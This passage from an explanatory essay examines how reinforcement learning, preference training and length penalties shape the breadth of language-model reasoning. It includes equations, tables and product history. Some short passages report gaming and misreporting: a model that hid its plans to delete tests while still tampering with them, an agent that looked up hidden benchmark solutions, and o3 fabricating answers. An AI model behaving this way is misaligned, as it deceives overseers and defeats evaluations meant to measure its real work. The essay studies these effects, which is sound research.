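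Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the spread of such habits mathematically. Let s be 1 if a response has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in how common the trait is equals

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection, in the case where a given response's trait never changes. Suppose 10% of traces list alternatives, and an update makes those traces 1.2 times as likely on average. The share of traces that list alternatives then rises by 2 percentage points, to 12%. The equation gives the same result whether the alternatives caused the extra success or just accompanied it.

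To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint suggesting an answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the training hints were right, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test, and the equation closely tracked the change. Copying a hint that is usually right does earn reward, so the habit isn't quite useless, but the result shows that a model can improve its score by learning to consider less.

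In a simpler simulation, with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, traits that correlated with good responses became more common even though the reward was not based on them. A trait that appeared in none of the responses could not spread.

Grading the trace as well as the answer is a possible remedy, but it has risks. OpenAI penalised a model for mentioning plans to cheat on programming tasks by deleting the tests. The model switched to long traces that appeared to work on the problem, but still tampered with the tests. A reward for traces that look exploratory could similarly teach a model to list options that have no effect on its answer.

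### Preference training and familiar answers

No program can check whether a story is good or a research plan is wise, so developers use people's preferences instead. In the usual procedure, raters compare two answers to the same request, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a reward r, and the standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

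P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The language model then trains on the reward model's ratings. Lambert says this training adjusts whole responses, whereas imitation adjusts one token at a time, and that it teaches the model which responses to avoid. He says it mainly shapes style and other subtle preferences. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, training on its ratings for too long can make answers worse, so developers usually penalize the language model for moving away from the starting model.

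With such a penalty, a small preference can turn into a large imbalance. If the penalty has strength β, and the starting model gives answer y a probability of p₀(y), the best achievable probabilities are

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y) / β)

If the starting model uses two story endings equally often and 55% of raters prefer the first, the formula for preferences gives them rewards that differ by 0.20. With β at 0.05, the first ending becomes 55 times as likely as the second, so the model uses it about 98% of the time. The nearly half of raters who prefer the second ending will hardly ever see it. The preprint by Luyten and van der Schaar cites earlier work that calls this preference collapse.

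Raters may also favour text because it is familiar, a tendency researchers call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and rate easily read material more favourably. The same probably applies to raters comparing two chatbot answers. But familiar text is also often clearer and more accurate, so preferring it isn't always a bias.

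Even a modest bias of this kind would sharpen a model's habits. Suppose the reward is the answer's true quality q(y) plus a bonus b log p₀(y) for being typical. The formula then becomes

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + b/β) exp(q(y) / β)

If two stories are equally good and the starting model writes them 90% and 10% of the time, setting b equal to β squares their probabilities. After renormalizing, the common story rises to 98.8% and the rare one falls to 1.2%. This is the calculation behind power sampling, except that training builds the result into the weights. Without the bonus, the stories would keep their 9-to-1 ratio.

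Typicality bias could therefore lead preference training to discourage exploration even when no rater objects to originality. If a model considers ten story ideas and chooses the strangest, a rater who sees only the story gives no credit for considering the other nine, and may mark the story down for being strange. But preference training can't be the only cause of lost diversity, because in the Think version of Olmo 3, most of the loss came during imitation, before any preference training.

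### AI judges and philosophical work

Developers can also replace human raters with a language model, which is cheaper and lets them grade far more open-ended work. But an August 2026 essay, *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, warns that training against an AI judge of philosophical quality would pull a model towards the judge's existing views.

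Training with a model judge could be worse than training on human preferences, as the story endings show. People split 55 to 45, and their disagreement limits the difference in reward between the endings. A judge that prefers the first ending every time rewards it as if everyone preferred it. If the judge also shares the trained model's defaults, an answer outside the quick response has to overcome the same preferences twice, once when the model chooses it and again when the judge scores it. A panel of different judges might help, though models from different companies often favour the same answers.

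The essay's larger conjecture is that RLVR itself may damage philosophical and conceptual thinking. Training might narrow the range of ideas, discourage models from admitting uncertainty, and make their writing formulaic in ways that hide weak reasoning. If so, a copy of the model saved partway through training might be better at philosophy than the finished one.

If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so guessing is always rewarded more than admitting uncertainty. The essay cites OpenAI's o3, which made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1. In philosophy, it is often right to reject a question or leave it open, and a model that has learned to always give an answer may be less likely to do either.

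No direct evidence supports the conjecture about philosophy. The essay's author knows of no evaluation that compares checkpoints with different amounts of each kind of training on such work, and concedes several points against the idea. Some of the measured loss of diversity may be in wording or in bad answers. RLVR also seems to make some outputs rarer without removing them, so sampling or prompting may bring them back. Philosophy also requires sustaining a long argument and checking each step, and RLVR probably improves both skills, so an early checkpoint might produce more ideas but be worse at finding out which are good.

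A comparison would be fairly easy to start, because several open model families come in base, instruction-following and reasoning versions. The essay suggests using questions with false premises, such as why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent, which he never did. Trained philosophers could then grade whether a model noticed the false premise, weighed alternatives and kept track of its uncertainty. But RLVR may have influenced even an early checkpoint, since many models learn to imitate traces from models already trained with it.

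### When correctness rewards favour search

On hard problems with checkable answers, rewarding only the outcome can encourage exploration. Suppose 90% of a model's traces follow the first approach to the end, while 10% try alternatives and back up when they get stuck. Applying p(r − J) to the second kind of trace, with r as its success rate, gives these updates:

| Problem | Success without search | Success with search | Update for search |
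|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 30% | +0.0225 |
| Easy, search harmless | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Easy, search harmful | 95% | 90% | −0.0045 |

On the hard problem, searching gets more reward than average and becomes more common, even though nobody grades the trace. On the easy problems, it has no advantage or a small disadvantage. In an equal mix of the three, the gain on the hard problem outweighs the loss on the easy ones. A model that learned a single habit for all three would search too much on easy problems, much as the models in Kang and colleagues' study kept returning to answers they already had.

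DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example of learned backtracking. Its developers first trained a version called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without example traces, and rewarding correct final answers and a simple format. As training went on, the traces grew longer, and the model more often rechecked its steps or tried another approach. The developers hadn't asked for these habits, so the result is good evidence that correctness rewards can favour them. The base model must already have backtracked occasionally by chance, or there would have been nothing to reinforce.

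Backtracking can become more common in this way while solutions become less varied, because the reward requires only one solution that works and does not increase if the model finds another.

Whether such habits extend beyond mathematics and code may depend on how varied the training is. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis about reward-seeking, in which a language model reasons explicitly about how to earn reward. In the toy model, even a strategy that is very rare at the start can become dominant if the training is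 varied enough.

Suppose a training run has 10,000 successful attempts to learn from. If they come from 10 environments, about 1,000 of them can reinforce a trick that works in only one environment. If they come from 1,000 environments, only about 10 can. In both cases, all 10,000 can reinforce a habit that helps in every environment.

Considering several approaches and dropping those that fail seems to be a general strategy of this kind, so varied training might favour it over memorised solutions. This is an inference, because the prediction concerns general strategies and neither work tests exploration. Seeking reward is also a general strategy, and when an AI judge supplies the reward, a model may do better by predicting what the judge will score highly than by comparing ideas. The argument also assumes that what a model learns in one environment carries over to others. A habit of backtracking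 learned in algebra may not help with a request for dinner ideas, because the first suggestion never visibly fails.

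## Evidence from products on cost, speed and demand for long reasoning

A reward for correct answers does not penalize length, but the company that runs a model pays for every token. If the company also subtracts a penalty for each token during training, the training rewards exploration only when it raises the expected reward for correct answers by more than the penalty for the extra tokens. Companies have commercial reasons to shorten reasoning in some products and to sell more of it in others.

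### What a long trace costs

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) lists OpenAI's standard rates for GPT-6 Astra as $10 per million tokens of new input and $50 per million tokens of output, including reasoning. A 100-token reply therefore costs half a cent, or about 50 cents if it follows a 10,000-token reasoning trace. These are the prices customers pay, and companies seldom publish their own costs.

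A reasoning trace also lengthens the wait, because a model generates tokens one after another. At 100 tokens a second, the short reply takes one second and the trace adds 100 seconds. Running several traces in parallel multiplies the cost but adds little to the wait.

Developers who connect their own software to a model usually pay by the token, so longer traces bring the provider more revenue. Users on free or flat-rate plans pay nothing extra for longer traces, and the provider bears the cost. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe reasoning effort as a credence good in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. Economists use this term for something whose value buyers can't judge even after using it. A user who gets a right answer at high effort never learns whether low effort would have been enough.

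Reasoning is only part of the cost of running an agent, because the model also rereads a growing record of its work at each of a task's many steps. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model. Output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the spending at low effort, and 2.5% of the tokens and 50.0% of the spending at maximum effort.

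Switching reasoning off can even raise the total cost. Sun, Kwon and colleagues found that on tasks GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it needed an average of 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. The total cost was 4.58 times as high with reasoning off as at low effort.

### How developers train effort settings

Many products let the user choose how much a model reasons. Ronacher explains that in GPT-OSS, this setting is just a line of text at the start of the prompt, such as "Reasoning: low". That line works because training has linked it to shorter traces.

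Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, describes two ways to create the link. Developers can train the model to imitate short traces when the prompt asks for low effort and long traces when it asks for high effort. They can also use RLVR with a length penalty that depends on the setting. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens and e is the requested effort, a simple version of the reward is

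R = c − λ(e) × L

where λ(e), the charge per token, is large at low effort and small at high effort. Inkling, an open model from the company Thinking Machines, learned its settings during reinforcement learning with a charge of this kind, though the company hasn't published the exact formula. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trains effort settings. Raschka suspects that it combines both methods.

Kimi K3's developers used a token budget instead. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a correct response earned 1 and a wrong one 0, but any response that went over the budget earned −1. Under this rule, going over the budget is worse than being wrong. Suppose that trying a second approach raises a model's success rate from 50% to 70%, but takes it over budget 15% of the time. If overruns are equally common in right and wrong attempts, the average reward falls from 0.50 to

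0.85 × 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.445

and training discourages the second approach. The developers started with a generous budget for the maximum setting and lowered it for the other two. They did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, then trained a single model to reproduce the behaviour of all nine resulting models.

### When a length penalty removes exploration

Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens and exploring alternatives adds 4,000 tokens to a trace, for a total penalty of 0.04. On an easy problem, exploration raises the success rate from 0.80 to 0.82. This gain of 0.02 is smaller than the penalty, so training makes exploration rarer. On a hard problem, exploration raises the success rate from 0.10 to 0.25, and the gain of 0.15 is much larger than the penalty. The table shows the net change in reward at three penalty levels.

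| Penalty per 1,000 tokens | Cost of exploring | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.008 | +0.012 | +0.142 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.02 | +0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.05 |

A model with effort settings could learn the behavior in all three rows, exploring widely at high effort and very little at low effort. A model that can't tell easy problems from hard ones has to explore the same amount on both. At the middle penalty, exploring is still worthwhile on average if more than about 15% of the problems are hard.

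GRPO changes this calculation because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group. Suppose a model solves a problem in all eight attempts, using 1,000 tokens in four of them and 5,000 in the other four. With the penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, the rewards are 0.99 and 0.95, the standard deviation is 0.02, and the advantages are +1 and −1. A penalty ten times smaller gives the same advantages. When only two of eight attempts succeed, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the same difference in length changes an attempt's advantage by only about 0.09. So even a tiny penalty strongly favours shorter attempts on problems that the model always solves.

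Penalising length does little harm in arithmetic, where further search would rarely change the answer. It could matter more for stories or advice. If a reward model gives eight acceptable stories nearly the same score, differences in length could decide which traces training reinforces. Training would then favour using the first idea over considering several plots. Whether this happens in commercial models depends on how developers penalise length in open-ended tasks, and they publish little about that.

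### A method for compressing reasoning

Models often settle on an answer long before a trace ends, which gives developers a reason to cut the rest. *ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write shorter traces by recording the model's shortest correct solution to each problem. A correct answer earns full credit if it is at most 10% longer than that record and half credit if it is longer than that. A wrong answer earns nothing. The target tightens only after the model solves the problem in fewer tokens.

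They also divided by the number of correct attempts instead of the standard deviation that GRPO uses, which weakens the training signal from problems the model already solves reliably.

The method cut Qwen3-8B's average response length by 77% across five sets of mathematics and science problems and improved accuracy on all five. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 65.6% while the average response shrank from 11,904 tokens to 4,581. Some of the gain may come from the extra training on about 40,000 mathematics problems, because the baseline is the model before that training.

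Bian and colleagues also varied the credit for long correct answers in a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Credit for a long correct answer | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9% | 12,019 | 81.0% | 4,636 |
| 0.7 | 35.8% | 7,557 | 84.8% | 2,343 |
| 0.5 (standard) | 28.8% | 5,350 | 82.2% | 1,417 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 2,781 | 70.4% | 651 |
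| 0 | 7.9% | 1,510 | 43.6% | 314 |

With the standard setting, the small model's answers became much shorter without losing accuracy, but a milder penalty would have raised its score on the harder test by seven more percentage points. Accuracy collapsed under the harshest penalty, which treats a long correct answer as wrong. Hard problems lost the largest share of their accuracy, as the simple reward calculation predicts if those problems depend more on longer reasoning.

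The study doesn't establish whether compression preserved diversity. Bian and colleagues measured the accuracy and length of single attempts, and the ratio between the two. A model could do well on all three measures and still lose rare solution methods, which would lower pass@k at large k. There is some reason to expect such a loss, because the shortest correct attempt is often one that happened to try the right approach first, so rewarding it favours committing early.

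Models trained with a length penalty can still benefit from longer reasoning. Kimi K2.5's developers found that a fixed token budget could leave a model unable to benefit from extra tokens, so they alternated between training with and without a budget, and applied it only to problems the model already solved reliably. Raschka reports that this cut tokens by 25% to 30% with little change in test scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a model trained with a linear length penalty and an effort setting. Reinforcement learning widened the range of settings over which more effort helped, and the finished model scored 41% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, at an effort setting of 512.

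### Token use in open and closed models

Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found in mid-2025 that open models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple questions such as the capital of Australia. Newer closed models used fewer tokens than older ones, while newer DeepSeek and Qwen models used more. The test had only five factual questions, six mathematics problems and a few logic puzzles, and all the models are now old.

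The pattern fits the idea that companies serving millions of users try to use fewer tokens. But GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, used the fewest tokens on the factual questions, so the developer may matter more than whether the weights are public. Nous Research suggests that developers of closed models wanted to cut costs and that developers of open models may have put test scores first, though neither motive is documented.

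Fewer tokens don't necessarily mean less exploration. On a problem about apple trees, DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 3,104 reasoning tokens and GPT-OSS 120B used 268. GPT-OSS wrote in clipped sentences with little formatting and rechecked its results far less often. It also answered the Monty Hall problem, a famous probability puzzle, almost at once, but reasoned at length about an altered version. A model trained to use fewer reasoning tokens may therefore save them on familiar questions and still explore on unfamiliar ones.

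### The ChatGPT router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that sent each ChatGPT request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* on 11 December 2025 that it was removing automatic switching for users of the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. GPT-5.2 Instant became the default for free users, who could still select the Thinking model from a menu. OpenAI said the change was meant "to maximize choice".

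WIRED reported another reason for the rollback, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. One unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day because reasoning models could take minutes to reply. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. The claim that daily use fell rests on that source alone, and neither the source nor OpenAI said by how much.

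Even if daily use did fall, slow answers may not have been the only cause. Fortune (2025) described a backlash after the launch, when OpenAI had to fix faulty routing and bring back an older model, GPT-4o, for some paying users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the December change as a way to save money. That is a reasonable inference, since the fast model is also the cheapest, but OpenAI didn't give saving money as a reason. OpenAI also kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, which suggests it still thought automatic reasoning was worth the cost for people who paid more.

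OpenAI's notes from the following weeks are better evidence about speed. On 10 January 2026, the company shortened the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". It made another small cut to Standard on 3 February. The next day it restored the longer Extended setting, which it had shortened by mistake in January. OpenAI says that it regularly adjusts default thinking times after experiments on the balance between quality and speed.

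These notes document decisions about which model answers and how long it reasons. They don't show that OpenAI trained its models to explore less. A company can change a default without altering the model's weights, by routing requests differently or editing the effort line in the prompt. The published training methods of several open models make it plausible that OpenAI also uses length penalties, and its models' short traces are consistent with this. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of any penalty, the tasks it covers or its effect on the range of ideas.

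### Speed and users' ratings

Waiting could also influence training indirectly, through people's ratings. compar:IA, a website run by the French government, shows users two anonymous answers to the same request and asks which they prefer. It had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) warn in *compar:IA* that users may rate slow models lower regardless of content, even though the site displays both answers together once they are ready. They don't measure this possible bias.

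If developers trained a model on such votes, a slow, thoughtful answer could lose to a quick one that was slightly worse. Ordinary preference training would avoid this problem when raters compare finished texts without waiting for them. Those raters may instead favour longer and more confident answers, a bias that Termignon and colleagues also mention. That would reward longer visible replies, but not necessarily longer reasoning traces.

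People can prefer the slower model when they judge mainly on quality. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that expert reviewers preferred o3-pro, a version of o3 that reasoned for longer, in every category tested, including writing help and business. These are the company's own results for a product it was selling. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI recommends o3-pro for hard questions where "waiting a few minutes is worth the tradeoff".

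OpenAI also tested o3-pro with a measure that counts a question as solved only if all four attempts are correct. A model that succeeds with probability s on each independent attempt meets this standard with probability s⁴. Raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 increases that probability from 41% to 66%, but increases pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct, only from 99.8% to 99.99%. Customers who want dependable answers benefit from the greater reliability even if the model finds no new solutions, so they may want long reasoning for reasons other than exploration.

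### What higher effort buys

Companies still sell long reasoning. In June 2026, ChatGPT's Pro subscribers could choose among Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and two Pro settings. Developer tools often reason at length by default. Kimi's coding tool defaults to its maximum setting, and *Thinking effort*, Thinking Machines' guide for developers, gives Inkling's default as 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

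Extra effort can produce large gains on difficult tasks for agents. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark of 180 spatial tasks, reports that Claude Opus 5 succeeded 35.0% of the time at low effort and 50.6% at maximum effort, while the average cost per task rose from $10.47 to $19.21. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on game development, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 7 of 47 tasks at low effort, 19 at high effort and 18 at maximum effort. The drop from 19 to 18 is a single task, so it is at most evidence that gains level off beyond high effort.

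On easier work, much of the extra spending is wasted. Sun, Kwon and colleagues tested eight models on mathematics, science and two kinds of agent task. On problems that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Models also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort, but a follow-up with four runs found that this happened about as often as chance would predict. In the original test, which ran each task only once per level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five new tasks and lost eight when it went from high to extra high effort on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

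Their analysis of the agents' steps is more informative about exploration. Checking changed the most with higher effort. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. As in Kang and colleagues' study of mathematics traces, much of the additional work was the model checking what it had already produced.

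At higher effort, GPT-5.6 Sol also used a strategy it seldom used at low effort. In SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, the official solution was hidden in each project's history. The model read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort. After Sun, Kwon and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Looking up the answer defeats the purpose of the test, but it is an example of more effort leading a model to an option outside its usual response.

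A cheaper way to use effort was to start at the lowest level and move up only after a check showed that the answer was wrong. This matched or beat the highest level's success rate for every model and test. It requires a reliable check, such as software tests, which isn't available for tasks like writing a wedding speech.

### Large searches with checkable results

Reliable checks also make it worthwhile to spend far more. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, which is about 100 years of work for a single agent if all of them ran throughout.

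OpenAI followed this in November with a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. A system that repeated the most popular guess, 2, would have been wrong. Andreas Maier (November 2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that decades of work had lowered the known upper limit to about 2.37, and that many researchers expected the answer to be 2.

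A model could not produce either result in a quick reply. It might state the right exponent by luck, but it would not give the proof. The results also show that a leading company will pay for an enormous amount of search when a program can reject the failures. This is strong evidence against the claim that commercial AI development generally discourages exploration.

It is much harder to say how much of the success came from exploration within individual traces. A project with 10,000 agents can try many approaches even if each agent follows only one. If each agent independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a route to the proof, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would succeed. Agents can also run programs, build on earlier results and use a proof checker to catch mistakes. Some reasoning within traces was surely necessary, because a long proof needs many steps that depend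 on one another, but those steps need not involve comparing alternatives.

The starting idea may not have come from the agents either. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method for the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a difficult method that someone else had suggested, which is weaker evidence that they can find unusual methods themselves. A fairer test of the traces would be to give two groups of agents the same problem, tools and total number of tokens, but have one group use many short traces and the other fewer long ones.

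Research that requires choosing experiments comes closer to testing how well a model weighs options. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. It used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

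This result is much better than that from the biochemical tasks, where models tended to propose experiments close to those they had already tried. Opus 5.5 is a different model, and AI research is probably more familiar to it than choosing ligands. But the study compares the model with human experts, so it can't show how much of the result came from written reasoning rather than the model's knowledge or the feedback from each experiment. Running the same tasks with thinking mode off would help to separate these effects.

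## Experiments that ask for or reward a wider search

A model that seldom gives unusual answers may be unable to produce good ones, or it may be able to but have no reason to. Researchers can't tell which from its ordinary behaviour, so they change the request or the reward and see whether the answers change. If a new prompt brings out good unusual answers, the model could already produce them, because prompting doesn't change its weights. Results from changing the reward are harder to interpret because training can also add ability, as it did on the Manufactoria puzzles.

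Most of these experiments make a model's separate answers differ. A smaller group tests the hypothesis more directly by making a model consider more options before or within a single reply.

### Asking for several answers at once

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models for several answers, each with a probability, instead of just one answer. Their prompt asks for five responses and tells the model to sample them at random, either from the full range of responses or only from those with a probability below 0.10.

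They think this works because typicality bias in preference data teaches models to give the most typical response to any request. For "tell me a joke about coffee", that is one familiar joke, but for a request for jokes with probabilities, it is a range of jokes distributed much as they are in the pretraining data. To check this, they asked for US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten runs, the stated probabilities came close to each state's frequency in a large pretraining dataset, while direct requests kept producing a few states such as California and Texas.

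Verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests that produced the same number of responses. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity and raised human raters' scores by 25.7%. Writing out alternatives in this way also gave more varied answers than telling the model to think step by step before writing a single joke.

Quality falls when the model has to write too many answers at once, which limits the gain from longer lists. Asking for probabilities may also add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when asked for a plain list and 87.2% when the same prompt also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were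 92.4% and 93.8%. However, Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that verbalized sampling had an advantage over plain lists in creative writing, so the value of the probabilities may depend on the task.

### Describing a range of answers and choosing from it

Verbalized sampling helps get an unusual option onto the list (the g in g × s), but someone still has to choose from it, and models are bad at choosing at random. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave the right probabilities.

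Across five tasks of this kind, the share of probability on the wrong answers was 0.52 when the model gave one answer per call and 0.03 when it described the distribution. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the 0.52 only to 0.43.

Repeating probabilities that are already in the prompt is easy, so these tasks barely test what the model knows. Jang and colleagues ran a harder test on GPT-4o with 100 questions from American opinion surveys. Pooling its answers as 100 simulated people gave an average error of 0.46 against the real survey results. Asking it once for the spread of public opinion reduced the error to 0.22, about the same as verbalized sampling on the same questions. GPT-4o could therefore describe a range of opinion that its individual answers did not show.

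Telling a model to avoid its most common answer doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of requests for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls, so much of the probability moved to one other number instead of spreading across the rest. A user who wants variety would do better to have a program pick at random from a list the model writes.

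Post-training seems to make this problem worse. The base version of the open model OLMo-2 was already an unreliable sampler, with an error of 0.24 on a similar set of tasks. The error rose to 0.32 after imitation training, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after RLVR.

### Listing ideas and revising them

In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), Deng, Brucks and Toubia asked people and models for ten fitness product ideas per session. They sorted each idea by its health goal, the psychological need it meets and its product form, using 28 categories in total. For each session, they fitted a straight line to the running total of different categories. The slope measures how quickly new categories appeared, up to a maximum of 3 per idea.

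By default, the model gave one idea at a time and could see its earlier ones. Under the list-and-revise prompt, it had to think of ten short titles, make them bolder and more different from one another, and then return the finished ideas.

| Source of ideas | Slope by default | Slope with list-and-revise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.023 | 1.354 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.992 | 1.410 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.895 | 1.204 |
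| People | 1.020 | 1.035 |

All three models covered more kinds of ideas with the new prompt, while the range barely changed for people following a similar procedure. Deng and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model, at low effort. By default its sessions were no broader than GPT-4o's, so it could search more widely but did so only with the new prompt.

Revision probably explains little of GPT-4o's gain. The prompt required it to return only the finished ideas, and GPT-4o has no hidden reasoning, so it had nowhere to write the titles or revise them. The request for ten different ideas in one reply may explain most of the gain. Deng and colleagues separately gave GPT-4o ten ideas that it had written one at a time and asked it to revise them. The slope rose only from 1.023 to 1.105, about a quarter of the gain in the main experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol could have made and revised its list in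 reasoning tokens, but the study doesn't show whether it did.

Deng and colleagues didn't measure how useful the ideas were. A bolder fitness product may be a worse one, so the result shows that the models could produce more varied ideas but not that they could produce better ones.

The study also shows that variety between sessions can rise while variety within each session falls. When each GPT-4o session took on a randomly chosen persona, such as a retired politician or a student who enjoys Zumba, 99 sessions covered 208 combinations of the three kinds of category, compared with 89 by default. This matched the number covered by a group of 99 people. But the slope within each session fell to 0.875, because the persona kept the model's ideas close to one theme. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of combinations only from 89 to 97, and at 2 the output was often incoherent.

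Using personas with the list-and-revise prompt gave the widest range. Groups of 83 sessions covered 240 combinations this way, compared with 196 for people. The personas gave each session a different starting point, and the prompt kept later ideas from staying too close to it.

### Reasoning in another language

In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), Xu and Zhang changed the language of the reasoning trace but kept the question and the answer in English. They started each trace with "Okay, the user is asking" translated into the chosen language, which led the model to continue in that language. They ended the trace with an English sentence so that the answer would be in English. They tested four open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, taking 15 answers to each of 100 questions from NoveltyBench. They counted answers as distinct if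 they would serve a user differently.

Reasoning in a language other than English raised the share of distinct answers by 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points, averaged over 14 languages. For Qwen3-8B, this meant about 5.4 distinct answers out of 15 instead of 4.3. Using a different language for each of the 15 samples raised the number to 6.6. Quality, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, fell by 1.0 to 2.2 points on a 100-point scale.

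Karouzos and colleagues found that suppressing reasoning hardly changed the diversity of Olmo 3's answers on most tasks. Xu and Zhang's result shows that the content of a trace can still matter. But a trace in Hebrew might follow a single path, as one in English might, and reach a different answer.

The average gain was smaller for all four models on 100 prompts from Infinity-Chat, another set of open-ended questions, ranging from 0.5 to 6.6 points. Some of the variety may have come from weaker performance. When the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reasoned in Hebrew, its share of distinct answers rose from 38% to 50%, but its quality score fell from 95.8 to 89.2.

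Simply asking for novel responses sometimes worked as well. Xu and Zhang measured how evenly a model's answers to World Values Survey questions spread over the options, on a scale from 0 to 100. Qwen3-32B scored 40.1 with English reasoning, 50.4 with mixed languages and 53.4 when asked for novel responses. For the three other models, mixed languages did better than asking for novelty.

### What rewarding pass@k changes

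Turning from prompts to training, one option is to reward a model for solving a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Its derivative with respect to p is

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

By the chain rule, the update for each problem is the update from ordinary correctness training multiplied by this derivative, so the derivative is the weight that training gives the problem. In ordinary training, k = 1 and every problem has a weight of 1.

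| Success rate per attempt | Weight when k = 4 | Weight when k = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.88 | 13.8 |
| 5% | 3.43 | 7.41 |
| 37% | 1.00 | 0.016 |
| 70% | 0.108 | below 0.000001 |

With k = 4, a problem the model solves 5% of the time counts about 32 times as much as one it solves 70% of the time, so training focuses less on problems the model already solves reliably and more on those it rarely solves.

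This reward doesn't directly favour a second way of solving the same problem. In the earlier example, the correct strategy the model used 60% of the time got six times the update of the one it used 10% of the time. Rewarding pass@4 multiplies both updates by 0.108, so the ratio stays at six to one, and the narrowing becomes much slower but doesn't reverse.

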